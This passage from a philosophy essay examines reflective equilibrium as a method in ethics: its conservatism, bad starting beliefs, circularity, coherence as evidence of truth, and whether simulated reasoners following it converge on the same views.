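The poster refutes the claim that the method can only tidy up a person's opinions. But someone who thinks the method is too conservative can answer that the other weights are the right ones, or that most people reason as if they were. To answer this objection, a defender needs an independent reason to prefer the favourable weights.

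Freivogel's thesis suggests that people who hold on too tightly to their initial commitments tend not to reach the state the method is supposed to aim at. He started the model from 500 random sets of commitments, using the seven sentences from its original illustration. With the standard weights, the process led to 628 different end states with the best available score, and 390 of them (62 per cent) were full equilibria, in which the theory implies exactly what the person accepts. When he swapped the weights of account and faithfulness, so that faithfulness to the initial commitments counted for more, only 24 of 979 such end states were full equilibria. One result was worse than the starting point, because a person who began with five consistent verdicts kept them all and adopted a principle that contradicted one of them. Her score was still 0.992, the same as the best score under the standard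 weights.

This result is some reason to avoid giving faithfulness too much weight, but a weaker one than it seems. Account measures the match that full equilibrium requires, so giving account more weight unsurprisingly produces more full equilibria. Brandt could accept the result and still ask why the match should matter so much.

It is also unclear whether more change is better. A person who stops believing that torture is wrong moves as far, on the measure of distance, as one who stops believing that slavery is permissible. The sentences in the simulations have no content, so nobody can say whether the final commitments are morally better than the initial ones. Freivogel himself says that such examples can't settle whether the improvement is enough to justify what a person ends up believing.

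*Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that we must assume for now that the method works only for a narrow range of problems. If so, philosophers can't count on it to change theories across their subject, whether or not it is too conservative.

### When nothing counts against a bad belief

The slaveholder had other beliefs that could count against slavery. Kelly and McGrath describe a harder case, a person who judges that morality occasionally requires us to kill at random and who may have no other beliefs that could count against that judgment.

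The formal model shows how such a person could reach equilibrium easily. In its seven-sentence example, one principle implies three of the verdicts. Suppose the principle is that everyone must occasionally kill at random, and the verdicts are that three particular random killings were required. If he begins with only those verdicts, he can adopt the principle and accept whatever else follows from it. His beliefs then match the principle's implications exactly, he relies on a single principle, and he has given up no belief, so he scores 1 on all three measures. His total score is therefore 1 however the measures are weighted, and Freivogel proves that no other position can score higher under any weighting.

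The simulations therefore do little to answer the complaint about bad starting points. Of Freivogel's three measures, only the one for inconsistency concerns a defect in the initial commitments, and this man's commitments are consistent. Giving more weight to account and systematicity would not help either, since he already has the highest possible score for both.

Critics sum up the problem as "garbage in, garbage out", because making false beliefs fit together can leave them false. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave a non-moral example in 1980, a roulette player who thinks a number is due because it hasn't come up for a while. His principle fits all the bets he is inclined to make, so he can be in narrow reflective equilibrium even though the principle is false.

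Wide reflective equilibrium does better with the gambler, because it requires him to consider probability theory. He can also record a few thousand spins and see that a number's absence makes no difference to its chance of coming up next. The random killer has no comparable results to check. He could learn how much his victims' families suffer, but this gives him a reason to stop only if he already thinks their suffering counts against killing. He could study what morality is for and might conclude that it exists to protect people, but he would give up his belief about killing only if he found that theory more convincing.

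### Whether any method could do better

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that no method can lead to reasonable conclusions from every starting point. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism. The scientist's conclusions will be unreasonable even if she seems to follow scientific procedure, and we don't blame the procedure. Yuri Cath suggests that people who start from beliefs radically different from ours may not be unreasonable in reaching equilibria that seem perverse to us.

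The comparison with science helps defenders of the method, but not enough. A creationist has to explain away fossils, which exist whatever she believes, and if nothing could shake her commitment, she is at fault for ignoring evidence. Someone who believes in killing at random need not ignore any evidence. He may be willing to give up the belief but find that nothing else he accepts counts against it.

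The reply is also easier to accept when bad starting points are rare and the method fails only one very strange man. But acceptance of slavery was common for much of history, and a method that could not help people raised to accept it would have failed when they most needed it. Defenders can fairly point out that most slaveholders, unlike the random killer, had many beliefs about pay, cruelty and families that they could have applied to the people they owned. If they were dishonest about where those beliefs led, a different method would probably not have helped them either.

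T. M. Scanlon answers that we don't have to approve of every equilibrium. In a passage Freivogel quotes, he distinguishes a person's being justified in accepting a principle from the principle's being justified. A person can reasonably believe he has good reasons for a principle even though considerations he doesn't know about undermine it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon adds that even when we know someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously, we need not conclude that he is justified in accepting the principles he reaches.

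This lets us say that the random killer is wrong, but it gives up the idea that conscientiously reaching equilibrium is always enough to justify a belief. Kelly and McGrath can accept that no advice would change his mind and still ask what makes his belief unjustified. Saying that he started in the wrong place answers them only if we can say what makes a starting place wrong.

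## Circularity, coherence and truth

If some starting places are wrong, then some beliefs must owe part of their standing to something other than how well they fit together. Critics say that reflective equilibrium leaves no room for this, because it tests principles by judgments and judgments by principles. Their complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. A principle gets its support only from the considered judgments it fits.
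2. Those judgments get their support only from the principles that fit them.
3. If two beliefs have no support except from each other, neither has any.
4. Therefore, reaching equilibrium supports neither the principles nor the judgments.

Goodman called this kind of circle virtuous, which in effect denies the third premise. But the premise is hard to deny in small cases. Suppose a tourist trusts a guidebook's praise of a restaurant only because a waiter down the street agrees with it, and trusts the waiter only because he agrees with the guidebook. The tourist seems to have no reason to trust either.

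Adding more beliefs to a circular justification doesn't obviously make it less circular. Cunningham explains that Daniels meant background theories to protect wide equilibrium from this charge by supplying grounds for a principle that don't come from the judgments it fits. But a theory of what morality is for needs support too, and someone who defends it by citing her principles is still arguing in a circle. Cunningham's own answer is that Rawls wanted people to justify principles together, so that the process draws on many people's judgments. That may help, but not if those judgments all come from the same source.

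### Where reasons stop

The circularity charge is part of an old puzzle about justification called the regress problem. Someone who is asked why the surgeon may not kill the visitor for his organs may answer that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to benefit others. If asked why that is wrong, she may say that people do not exist for one another's use. The same question can be asked about each answer. Her reasons either go on forever, return to one she has already given, or stop at a claim for which she gives no reason.

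Foundationalists think a chain of reasons can end. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, says they take some beliefs to be justified independently of their relations to other beliefs, and the rest to depend on inference from those. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its place in a system of beliefs that fit together, so justification need not be linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Brink's version, in which the beliefs stand in logical, probabilistic and explanatory relations to one another.

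Most philosophers have read reflective equilibrium as coherentist. Rawls encouraged this reading by describing justification as a matter of "everything fitting together into one coherent view". He also allowed people to revise any judgment, whereas older foundationalists had usually claimed that their foundations were beyond doubt.

### Foundations that can be revised

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium a Coherentist Model?*, Ebertz (1993) argues that it is not, and that anyone who uses the method to seek justification is relying on a modest form of foundationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main consideration in favour of this reading is that a person's considered judgments can guide the process merely because she holds them, while she must reject any principle, however elegant, that she can't bring those judgments to agree with. The foundationalism is modest because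 she may still give up a judgment later.

Michael DePaul argued in 1986 that reflective equilibrium and foundationalism don't compete, because one is a method of constructing theories and the other is an account of what justifies beliefs. Ebertz finds this persuasive but defends the stronger claim that the method needs foundations.

McMahan's reading is similar, and his example shows how such foundations work. Someone unsure about abortion might start from a firmer belief, that killing a person is much worse than killing a mouse, and ask what explains the difference. She might notice that killing a dog also seems worse than killing a mouse, perhaps because the dog loses more by dying. If the same explanation applied to people, killing an old man would be less wrong than killing a young one, which seems false. So she has to look for something else that matters in killing persons, and then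 ask whether a fetus has it. At each step, she treats certain intuitions as reliable unless she finds a reason to doubt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an alternative to coherentism that still lets people revise their intuitions.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, also reject coherentism but give individual judgments less authority. In what they call moderate foundationalism, a judgment can be justified by its own credibility alone. They prefer a weak form, in which some judgments must have a little credibility of their own, but never enough to be justified unless coherence with other judgments increases it. They point out that Goodman held this view of coherence in 1952, three years before the book in which he praised the virtuous circle. Knight similarly describes the method as a balance between coherentism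 and a foundationalism whose foundations may be mistaken.

These readings all answer the circularity charge by rejecting its second premise. If a judgment has some support before anyone compares it with a principle, the two don't depend entirely on each other. The first premise may also be false. Someone might find the principle "People do not exist for one another's use" plausible before she has thought about surgeons or trolleys, and it would then have some support of its own.

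### Coherent fiction

Whether reflective equilibrium can justify moral beliefs depends on whether moral judgments have any credibility to start with. Coherence alone isn't evidence of truth, since the events in a good detective novel fit together better than those in most people's diaries. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given any reason to think that the moral beliefs a person holds more strongly are more credible. If they aren't, her beliefs could cohere perfectly and still be false.

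One possible answer is epistemic conservatism, the view that believing something already gives a person some justification for it. Ebertz notes that some philosophers defend this view. It would supply the missing credibility, but it would do so for everyone's beliefs, including those of the man who believes in killing at random.

Beisbart and Brun reply more carefully that the method needs credible judgments only at the end, when it is supposed to justify something. Along the way, a person can use theories about memory, testimony or intuition to find judgments that have no credibility, and drop them. Beisbart and Brun also think it plausible that normal people can tell reasonably well which of their beliefs are credible. They admit that this is an assumption, but argue that everyone except a sceptic about justification has to make it.

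However, one can be a sceptic only about moral judgment. Brandt could trust people to know when they are remembering clearly and still doubt that they know when they are judging well about right and wrong. People can discover false memories by consulting photographs or asking others who were there, but it is less clear how they would discover that their sense of what is morally credible was wrong.

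Beisbart and Brun acknowledge a second difficulty. If no judgment is credible enough to be justified on its own, coherence must provide the rest of the justification, and someone must show that it can. They leave this task to formal work on probability and assume that it will succeed.

### Agreeing witnesses

Much of that work starts from a comparison that C. I. Lewis made in 1946. Several witnesses, each fairly unreliable, tell the same story without having spoken to one another. They would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood by chance, so their agreement can make the story very probable even though no single report would.

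Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Three witnesses report that it is true, and each would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. The reports are independent if, once we hold fixed whether the claim is true, one report makes the others no more or less likely. In that case, each report multiplies the odds by 3. If the second and third witnesses copied the first, only one report counts. If the witnesses would have been just as likely to say the same thing had the claim been false, the odds stay at 1 to 9.

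| The three reports | Odds afterwards | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 to 9 | 0.75 |
| Copies of one report | 3 to 9 | 0.25 |
| Worthless | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |

The witnesses' stories cohere equally well in every row. Coherence can make a large difference here, but only if the reports are independent and each has some credibility. The tourist may therefore be in a better position than he seemed. If the guidebook and the waiter each have a little credibility, and the waiter has never read the guidebook, their agreement is evidence that the restaurant is good.

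Only a little credibility is needed. In Brun's earlier example, learning that someone accepts a judgment raises its probability from 10 to 15 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Twelve independent reports, each multiplying the odds by that much, would raise a claim's probability from 10 to above 95 per cent.

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour argued that agreement among enough independent witnesses could justify believing them even if none had any initial credibility, because the best explanation of their agreement would be that their story is true. Michael Huemer objected in 1997 that if each report leaves the odds unchanged, any number of independent reports will also leave them unchanged. Erik Olsson later developed the same kind of objection at length. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann added in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee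 that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when other things are equal.

Huemer returned to the question in 2007 and defended part of BonJour's claim. Reports that are worthless individually can be valuable together if they are not independent in the strict sense. For example, a detective might have ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses. There is a 10 per cent chance that both witnesses know who did it and are honest. Otherwise both are lying, and each names one of the nine innocent suspects at random.

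Suppose the first witness names Smith. If Smith is guilty, the chance of this was 0.1, because only an honest witness would name him. If he is innocent, it was 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1, so the report alone doesn't change the probability that he is guilty. Now suppose the second witness also names Smith. The chance of both naming him was 0.1 if he is guilty and only 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 0.011, if he is innocent. The first figure is nine times the second, so the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Liars choosing at random rarely pick the same name, so the agreement is evidence that the witnesses are honest.

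A coherentist can use this result whenever people who are wrong would be wrong in different ways, but not if the liars agreed beforehand to name Smith.

### Judgments that share a source

A person's moral judgments can support a claim in the way that the witnesses' reports do. Suppose she thinks it would be wrong to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others, for a surgeon to kill a patient for organs that would save five, or for a judge to frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. These judgments fit one another and the claim that it is wrong to use someone's death as a means of saving others. How much they support that claim depends on how she formed them.

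Suppose that she would reach each verdict with a probability of 60 per cent if the claim were true and 20 per cent if it were false. Each verdict is then three times likelier if the claim is true, as before. But there is also a 10 per cent chance that her upbringing would have given her all three verdicts whatever the truth. The chance of her reaching all three is:

- If the claim is true: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.6³), or about 0.294
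- If the claim is false: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2³), or about 0.107

Together, her verdicts multiply the odds by only 2.7 instead of 27, raising the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.23. This is slightly lower than it would be if two of the verdicts had been copies of the first. Even a 1 per cent chance of such an upbringing would limit the probability to 0.58.

More verdicts of the same kind would make things worse. If ten of them agreed and her upbringing could have produced all ten, the probability would fall back almost to 0.1. Ten separate judgments would rarely all come out the same way, even if the claim were true, so her upbringing becomes much the likelier explanation. (The figures assume that such an upbringing is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Someone who trusts her parents' moral sense would dispute that.)

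A moral theory can shape a person's intuitions, as an upbringing can. McMahan observes that this happens gradually to some people who are committed to a theory, and that their intuitions still come to them without conscious inference. Someone who has been a utilitarian for twenty years may find it obvious that the bystander should push the stranger. If the theory produced her verdict, their agreement is not independent evidence for the theory. In 1951, Rawls required that considered judgments not come from consciously applying a principle. He later dropped the requirement, but it would not have excluded her judgment anyway, since she does not consciously apply one.

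Reflective equilibrium also creates agreement, much as witnesses do when they meet to settle their story. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each of a person's three verdicts changes the odds by a factor of 3. If two verdicts support the claim and the third counts against it, the odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. Three independent verdicts in favour would have raised the probability to 0.75. But if she revises the third verdict to fit the claim, the probability stays at 0.25, because her evidence is still two reports in favour and one against.

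She does gain something if she revises the third verdict because she has found, on separate grounds, that it was worthless. Its effect on the odds then disappears, and the probability rises to 0.5. The gain comes from her reason for distrusting the verdict, so she would have gained as much by dropping the verdict without replacing it.

### Accepting the most probable theory

Finnur Dellsén has used probability to describe the equilibrium state. In his account, which Brun and colleagues summarise, a person's judgments are her credences, meaning how confident she is in each claim. She is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that her credences make most probable. A theory is comprehensive if it answers every question at issue.

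Suppose she instead accepted any claim she gave a high enough probability, say at least 0.75. If she gave each of three unrelated moral claims a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three were true would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, so she would accept each claim but not the claim that all three are true. Dellsén avoids this by having her choose a whole theory at once. Since a single consistent theory implies everything she accepts, her accepted claims can't conflict.

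A drawback is that she may accept things she thinks are probably false. Suppose a murderer asks her where his intended victim is hiding. She gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory on which lying is always wrong, 0.35 to utilitarianism and 0.25 to a theory on which more important duties can override the duty not to lie. The last two both allow her to lie to the murderer, so she is 60 per cent confident that the lie is permissible. But the first theory is the most probable, so in equilibrium she accepts that the lie is wrong.

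This partly explains why some philosophers defend a theory while admitting that one of its verdicts looks mistaken. In Dellsén's sense, accepting a claim means using it as a premise for some purpose, such as understanding a subject, which one can do without believing it. Beisbart and Brun also think reflective equilibrium aims at understanding, not knowledge. They allow trade-offs between accuracy and other aims, so a person might choose a moral principle that is easy to apply over a slightly more accurate one. Folke Tersman, by contrast, thinks the method aims at moral truth.

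Understanding is a reasonable aim in a seminar, but the person with the murderer at her door needs to know whether to lie. It would be odd for her to act on a verdict she thinks is probably wrong. Dellsén's account doesn't require this, since it leaves her credences unchanged.

The account also does not answer Brandt's objection. The laws of probability limit how a person's credences relate to one another, but not how they relate to the truth. Someone could be 99 per cent confident that morality requires killing at random, adjust their other credences to match, and still meet both of Dellsén's conditions.

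### The comparison with observation

Scientists face a similar problem but still learn about the world. They test theories against observations, and sometimes reject an observation because it conflicts with a good theory. For example, the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, but astronomers don't revise their theories to fit this appearance. If it is reasonable to treat observations as credible but open to correction, perhaps we can treat considered judgments the same way.

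We can explain why observation usually works, but no comparable account of moral judgment has general support. When we see the moon, its light reaches the eye, and the theory that describes this also lets us predict when we are likely to make mistakes. Daniels answered in 1979 that it was too early to demand such an account of moral judgment, since people relied on observations to develop the scientific theory that explains why observations are reliable. Astronomers, for example, had good reason to trust their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work.

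That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the explanation first, but the astronomers had other ways of checking their observations. They could predict an eclipse and see whether it happened. They could also compare records of the same event from observers in two cities, since whatever made one observer unreliable would probably not affect the other. A photograph shows that the moon is the same size at the horizon as overhead. Someone who wonders whether the wrongness of the push is a moral illusion has no comparable check. She can consult other judgments, but they may share the same fault.

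McMahan points out that moral theories, like moral judgments, lack such checks. We let physicists overrule our common-sense beliefs about matter because their theories explain and predict so much and give us so much control over nature. No moral theory has credentials like these, and philosophers don't agree on what would count as credentials. McMahan thinks that when a theory conflicts with a strong intuition, we can be fairly confident that the theory isn't supported well enough to require us to give up the intuition. This is a good reason not to defer to theories, but as McMahan acknowledges, it gives the intuition no positive support.

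### What there is to be right about

The argument so far rests on the realist view that moral judgments report something that is true or false whatever the person thinks. This is why a realist needs the judgments to be independent and at least slightly reliable. Removing the contradictions from a set of beliefs makes it possible for all of them to be true, but they could still all be false. A realist who wants coherence to count as evidence of truth therefore needs an answer to Brandt.

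Brandt's objection doesn't apply if reflective equilibrium is only meant to describe a person's sense of justice. Rawls said in 1974 that the search for equilibrium could be seen as "a kind of psychology" that leaves open whether there are objective moral truths. Such a description has to fit the person's judgments even if they all came from her upbringing, just as a linguist's description has to fit a speaker's grammar even if she learned it all from her parents. But the description gives her no reason to keep her sense of justice as it is.

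Constructivists hold that moral truths, or at least the right principles, result from some procedure of reasoning and don't exist independently of it. Ebertz explains that Rawls, in lectures published in 1980, suggested that justifying principles of justice means showing that they are reasonable for people in a free and democratic society, not that they are true. Those people share certain ideas, such as that citizens are free and equal, and Rawls builds his principles from these ideas. Their origin in a common culture is no objection, because the principles are meant for people who share that culture. But Ebertz notes that the ideas then act as foundations too. If people gave them up, the principles would no longer be the ones reasonable for people who see things as they now do.

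Sharon Street gives coherence a larger role. Having made an evolutionary argument against realism, she proposes that a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has this reason would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. On this view, there is no further truth that a fully coherent set of judgments could miss, so Brandt's fiction would be true. People can still be wrong, because a judgment that fits their other judgments today may not fit them once they have noticed all the implications. The witness model could still apply to whether a judgment would survive further scrutiny, since survival is more likely when several separate lines of thought lead to the same judgment.

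Philosophers have imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and whose other values give him no reason to stop. Street accepts that, on her view, he has reason to torture them. She thinks such a person would be very unlike any actual human being, and that the rest of us would have every reason to lock him up. A realist can say that Caligula is making a terrible mistake, but has to explain how we know this when his judgments fit together as well as ours do.

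## Whether different reasoners reach the same equilibrium

A perfectly coherent Caligula and equally coherent critics could all use reflective equilibrium correctly and still disagree about torture. Rawls did not claim that even one person would have a unique equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he accepted that the result might depend on the judgments the person starts with and the course their reflection takes.

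Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguish intrapersonal convergence, in which one person would always reach the same equilibrium from the same starting point, from interpersonal convergence, in which different people would reach the same equilibrium. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because people can't be sure of agreeing with one another if each of them could have reached a different equilibrium.

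The same person can reach different equilibria from the same starting judgments. In the formal model, which has only seven sentences, a random choice between two equally good theories determined whether the person ended up accepting or rejecting sentence s4. Real people have the further problem that their verdicts on trolley cases depend on which case they read first.

### Why disagreement might count against the method

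Kelly and McGrath set this problem aside and ask about interpersonal convergence. They suggest an argument in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), which Baumgaertner and Lassiter quote in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). In outline:

1. A good method for investigating a subject should bring rational people who follow it perfectly closer to agreement over time.
2. People who start from different judgments can follow reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with very different views.
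3. Therefore, reflective equilibrium is not, by itself, a good method for investigating morality.

The first premise is most plausible if moral questions have answers that don't depend on us. Someone who only wants to describe her own sense of justice has no reason to expect her description to fit anyone else. The philosopher Michael Smith seems to hold that moral realism is true only if rational inquirers would converge on one moral view. If he is right, permanent disagreement among careful people would count against moral realism as well as against the method.

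Convergence alone would not show that a method is good. A group of planters who all started out in favour of slavery might reach the same equilibrium and all be wrong. But if two people reach contradictory conclusions about the same moral fact, at least one of them has made a mistake that the method didn't correct.

Kelly and McGrath support the second premise by pointing to differences in people's starting judgments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think this leaves out another cause of disagreement. They built a computer simulation in which people who start with the same views can still end up with different ones, because the method doesn't tell them how to resolve each conflict.

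### Ten agents and thirty-two cases

In the simulation, a case is a string of answers to five yes/no questions, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. A principle, or "rule", consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. We can use this to represent a principle about when someone may cause a death, with these five questions:

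1. Does the act save more people than it kills?
2. Does it only redirect an existing danger?
3. Is the death merely a side effect?
4. Does the agent avoid touching the victim?
5. Has the victim agreed to die?

The switch case is then YYYYN. Pushing the stranger off the footbridge is YNNNN, and dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever is YNNYN. Suppose someone's central case is the switch and her tolerance is 0.2, or a difference in one feature out of five. Her rule permits turning the trolley but forbids the push, which differs from the switch in three features, and the trapdoor, which differs in two.

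She now considers a looping track with a man on it who has agreed to die (YYNYY). Turning the trolley onto him seems permissible to her, but the case differs from the switch in two features, so her rule forbids it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter allow four responses to such a conflict. She can ignore the intuition, change the tolerance, change the central case, or postpone the decision. If she postpones it, she loses the intuition, and whatever rule she has by then settles the verdict. The other responses have these results:

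| Response | New central case | Differences allowed | Willing man on the loop | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the intuition | YYYYN (unchanged) | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Raise the tolerance | YYYYN (unchanged) | 2 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Change the third feature of the central case | YYNYN | 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Change the fifth feature of the central case | YYYYY | 1 | Permitted | Forbidden |

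The last two responses each change one feature of the central case. An agent who doesn't rank some features above others picks between them at random. If she has no intuition about the trapdoor, her verdict on it may depend on the random choice she made about the man on the loop.

An agent is in equilibrium once she has classified every case in line with her rule. With five features, there are 32 possible central cases and four tolerances that permit some cases but not all. This gives 32 × 4 = 128 equilibria, excluding the two in which she permits everything or nothing. If all 128 were equally likely, two agents would reach the same one by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

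Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the simulation with groups of ten agents who worked separately. They ensured that every agent reached some equilibrium, partly by never letting an agent reclassify a case. When the agents in a group started with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Agents who started with the same rule diverged less, but they diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to choose differently.

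Agents who usually resolved conflicts by changing their tolerance had fewer options, so they agreed more often than those who changed their central case. But some lowered their tolerance so far that they could no longer accept any case. Groups came closest to full agreement when the agents shared a starting rule, a usual way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people had so much in common.

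### Why more intuitions made things worse

Agents with the same intuitions disagree more when they have more of them. This is odd, because one would expect additional evidence to rule out some of the 128 equilibria. It happens partly because Baumgaertner and Lassiter assigned the intuitions at random in most runs.

Suppose an agent has intuitions about 16 of the 32 cases, and each intuition is equally likely to be for or against. These intuitions can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. Only 130 sets of verdicts fit a rule, even counting the two trivial equilibria, so at most about one pattern in 500 can fit any rule. Nearly every agent therefore has to give up some intuitions, and different agents give up different ones.

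Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried intuitions that followed a pattern, in which a case could seem acceptable only if its last answer was yes and unacceptable only if it was no. The pattern helped agents agree when they had few intuitions, but made no noticeable difference once they had intuitions about more than a tenth of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that the additional intuitions acted like noise.

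Another explanation is that the agents had no way to express the pattern. In the trolley example, the pattern would be that an act is permissible if and only if the victim has agreed. That principle depends on one feature alone, whereas a rule that counts differences from a central case gives every feature the same weight. The more intuitions of this kind an agent has, the less likely any available rule is to fit them all.

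Kelly and McGrath suggest that people might converge if they started only from justified judgments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter represent such people as agents with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases, and report that even these agents need not converge. But people can share judgments that aren't justified, and justified judgments would presumably be easier to bring under a common principle than random ones. The simulation therefore doesn't refute the suggestion.

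In a later paper, which Brun and colleagues summarise, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let agents tell their neighbours how they had classified each case. An agent whose rule and intuition conflicted could decide the case by treating a neighbour's verdict as a precedent. Groups with more connections between agents were more likely to converge.

This time, the intuitions all fitted a single rule that the agents had to discover. When all seven agents in a group had an intuition about every case, the largest cluster who agreed always settled on the correct rule, whether or not the agents communicated. Precedents helped when the agents had fewer intuitions, but even groups in which every agent heard from all the others sometimes failed to agree.

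When agents reach agreement by following precedent, the first to announce a verdict can influence everyone who considers the case later, so the group might have agreed on something else if another agent had gone first. Like witnesses who have heard one another's stories, the agents no longer provide independent evidence. Courts have other reasons to follow precedent, such as treating similar defendants alike, but a philosopher who accepts a verdict only because it is in the textbooks shouldn't count her agreement as further support for it.

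### Views that move closer together

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. He used the model by Beisbart and colleagues, which scores theories and commitments for account, systematicity and faithfulness. He generated 13,000 random patterns of implication among seven sentences and gave each pattern two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He then checked which of them led to full equilibria. A full equilibrium is a state that has the best available score and in which the theory implies exactly what the person accepts.

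Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77 per cent) led to only one. To test interpersonal convergence, Freivogel looked at the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of these pairs (27 per cent), both starting points led to the same one. He concludes that neither a single starting point nor a pair is guaranteed to lead to just one equilibrium, and he expects convergence to be rarer in realistic problems because they involve far more sentences.

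But two people can move closer without reaching the same view. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Of the pairs that began incompatible, 27 per cent became compatible, while 17 per cent of those that began compatible became incompatible. Compatible pairs can become incompatible when the only theories that fit both people's commitments are unattractively complicated, so each person chooses a simpler theory that contradicts the other's.

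He also measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If two people contradict each other on a sentence, their score drops twice as much as it does if only one of them has a view on it. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

Freivogel suggests that systematicity explains the increase in agreement, because it limits people to theories that imply a lot from a few principles. He repeated the simulations with other weights:

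| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible pairs, before and after | Average similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 |

These results are consistent with Freivogel's explanation but don't establish it. Agreement was lowest when systematicity had the least weight, but faithfulness, which keeps people close to where they started, also had far more weight in that row. In the other three rows, where faithfulness stays at 0.10, raising systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 leaves the share of compatible results at 31 per cent. Raising it to 0.55 increases the share greatly, but more of those pairs were compatible to begin with. The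 starting figures differ because Freivogel counts only pairs that reach full equilibria, and the weights affect which pairs do.

If he is right about the cause, a realist should be careful about what she infers from the agreement. Two people who both prefer simple theories may agree partly because of that preference. Their agreement is then good evidence for a theory only if there is some reason to expect moral truths to be simple.

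### Whether anything goes

Some critics fear that the method could justify almost any view. Sem de Maagt has suggested that there might be as many equilibria as starting points. Freivogel tested this on 30 patterns of implication among seven sentences, starting from every possible set of initial commitments. A person can accept, reject or take no view on each sentence, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 sets, excluding the one with no commitments. In a typical pattern, 870 of these sets led to full equilibria, but to only 22 different ones.

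This is a good answer to de Maagt, but it is less reassuring to someone who cares about a particular question. The method reduced the number of complete outlooks but did not settle any single question for everybody. In all 30 patterns, every sentence belonged to at least one full equilibrium, and so did its negation. If one sentence said that torture is always wrong, some people would accept it and others would reject it.

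Freivogel replies that these people started from different commitments. When he looked at each starting point separately, only 8 of 30,879 led to a group of equilibria that included every sentence and its negation. He adds that people who discover a drastic disagreement should reconsider their views, but the agents in his model never meet.

### How the two simulations differ

The two simulations conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's best-known result, agents begin with the same rule, so they can only stay together or move apart. Freivogel's agents begin with random commitments and are usually incompatible, so they can move much closer together.

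The studies also measure agreement differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mainly count how many equilibria ten agents reach, while Freivogel compares two people at a time. If there were four equally likely equilibria, two people would reach the same one a quarter of the time, close to the 27 per cent that Freivogel found. Ten people would all reach the same one only about once in 262,000 attempts (4⁹). Freivogel's figures are therefore no reason to expect a whole group to agree.

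Some of the difference comes from how the agents reason. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation, an agent considers one case at a time and can never reverse a verdict, so an early choice limits every later one. Freivogel's agents can see all the sentences from the start and revise any commitment. They also share a scoring system under which one option usually scores highest, and they choose at random only to break ties.

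Real people resemble both groups in some ways. They meet cases one at a time, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter assume, but they can change their minds about old verdicts, as Thomson did about the switch. They also compare theories for simplicity, though they don't all give it the same weight. I expect them to diverge more than Freivogel's agents because of these different weights and because nobody can consider every option.

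### Comparing the steps

Critics often cite disagreement to charge the method with relativism. If two people have used it well and hold contradictory views, each view seems to be justified, so justification seems to depend on the person. T. M. Scanlon replies that we should first find out where their reasoning diverged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks whether they started with different considered judgments, adjusted their judgments differently, or considered different principles. At each point, we can ask which of them made the better decision and whether we should now revise our own.

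Suppose Anna and Ben both began with the switch as their central case and then considered the willing man on the loop. Anna changed the third feature and now permits the trapdoor, while Ben changed the fifth and forbids it. The simulation treats their choices as equally good. But Ben can point out to Anna that the man's consent is the obvious reason it seemed permissible to turn the trolley onto him. Anna's revision leaves out consent and so permits using someone who hasn't agreed. She may decide that Ben made the better choice, even though both revisions fitted every verdict they had reached by then.

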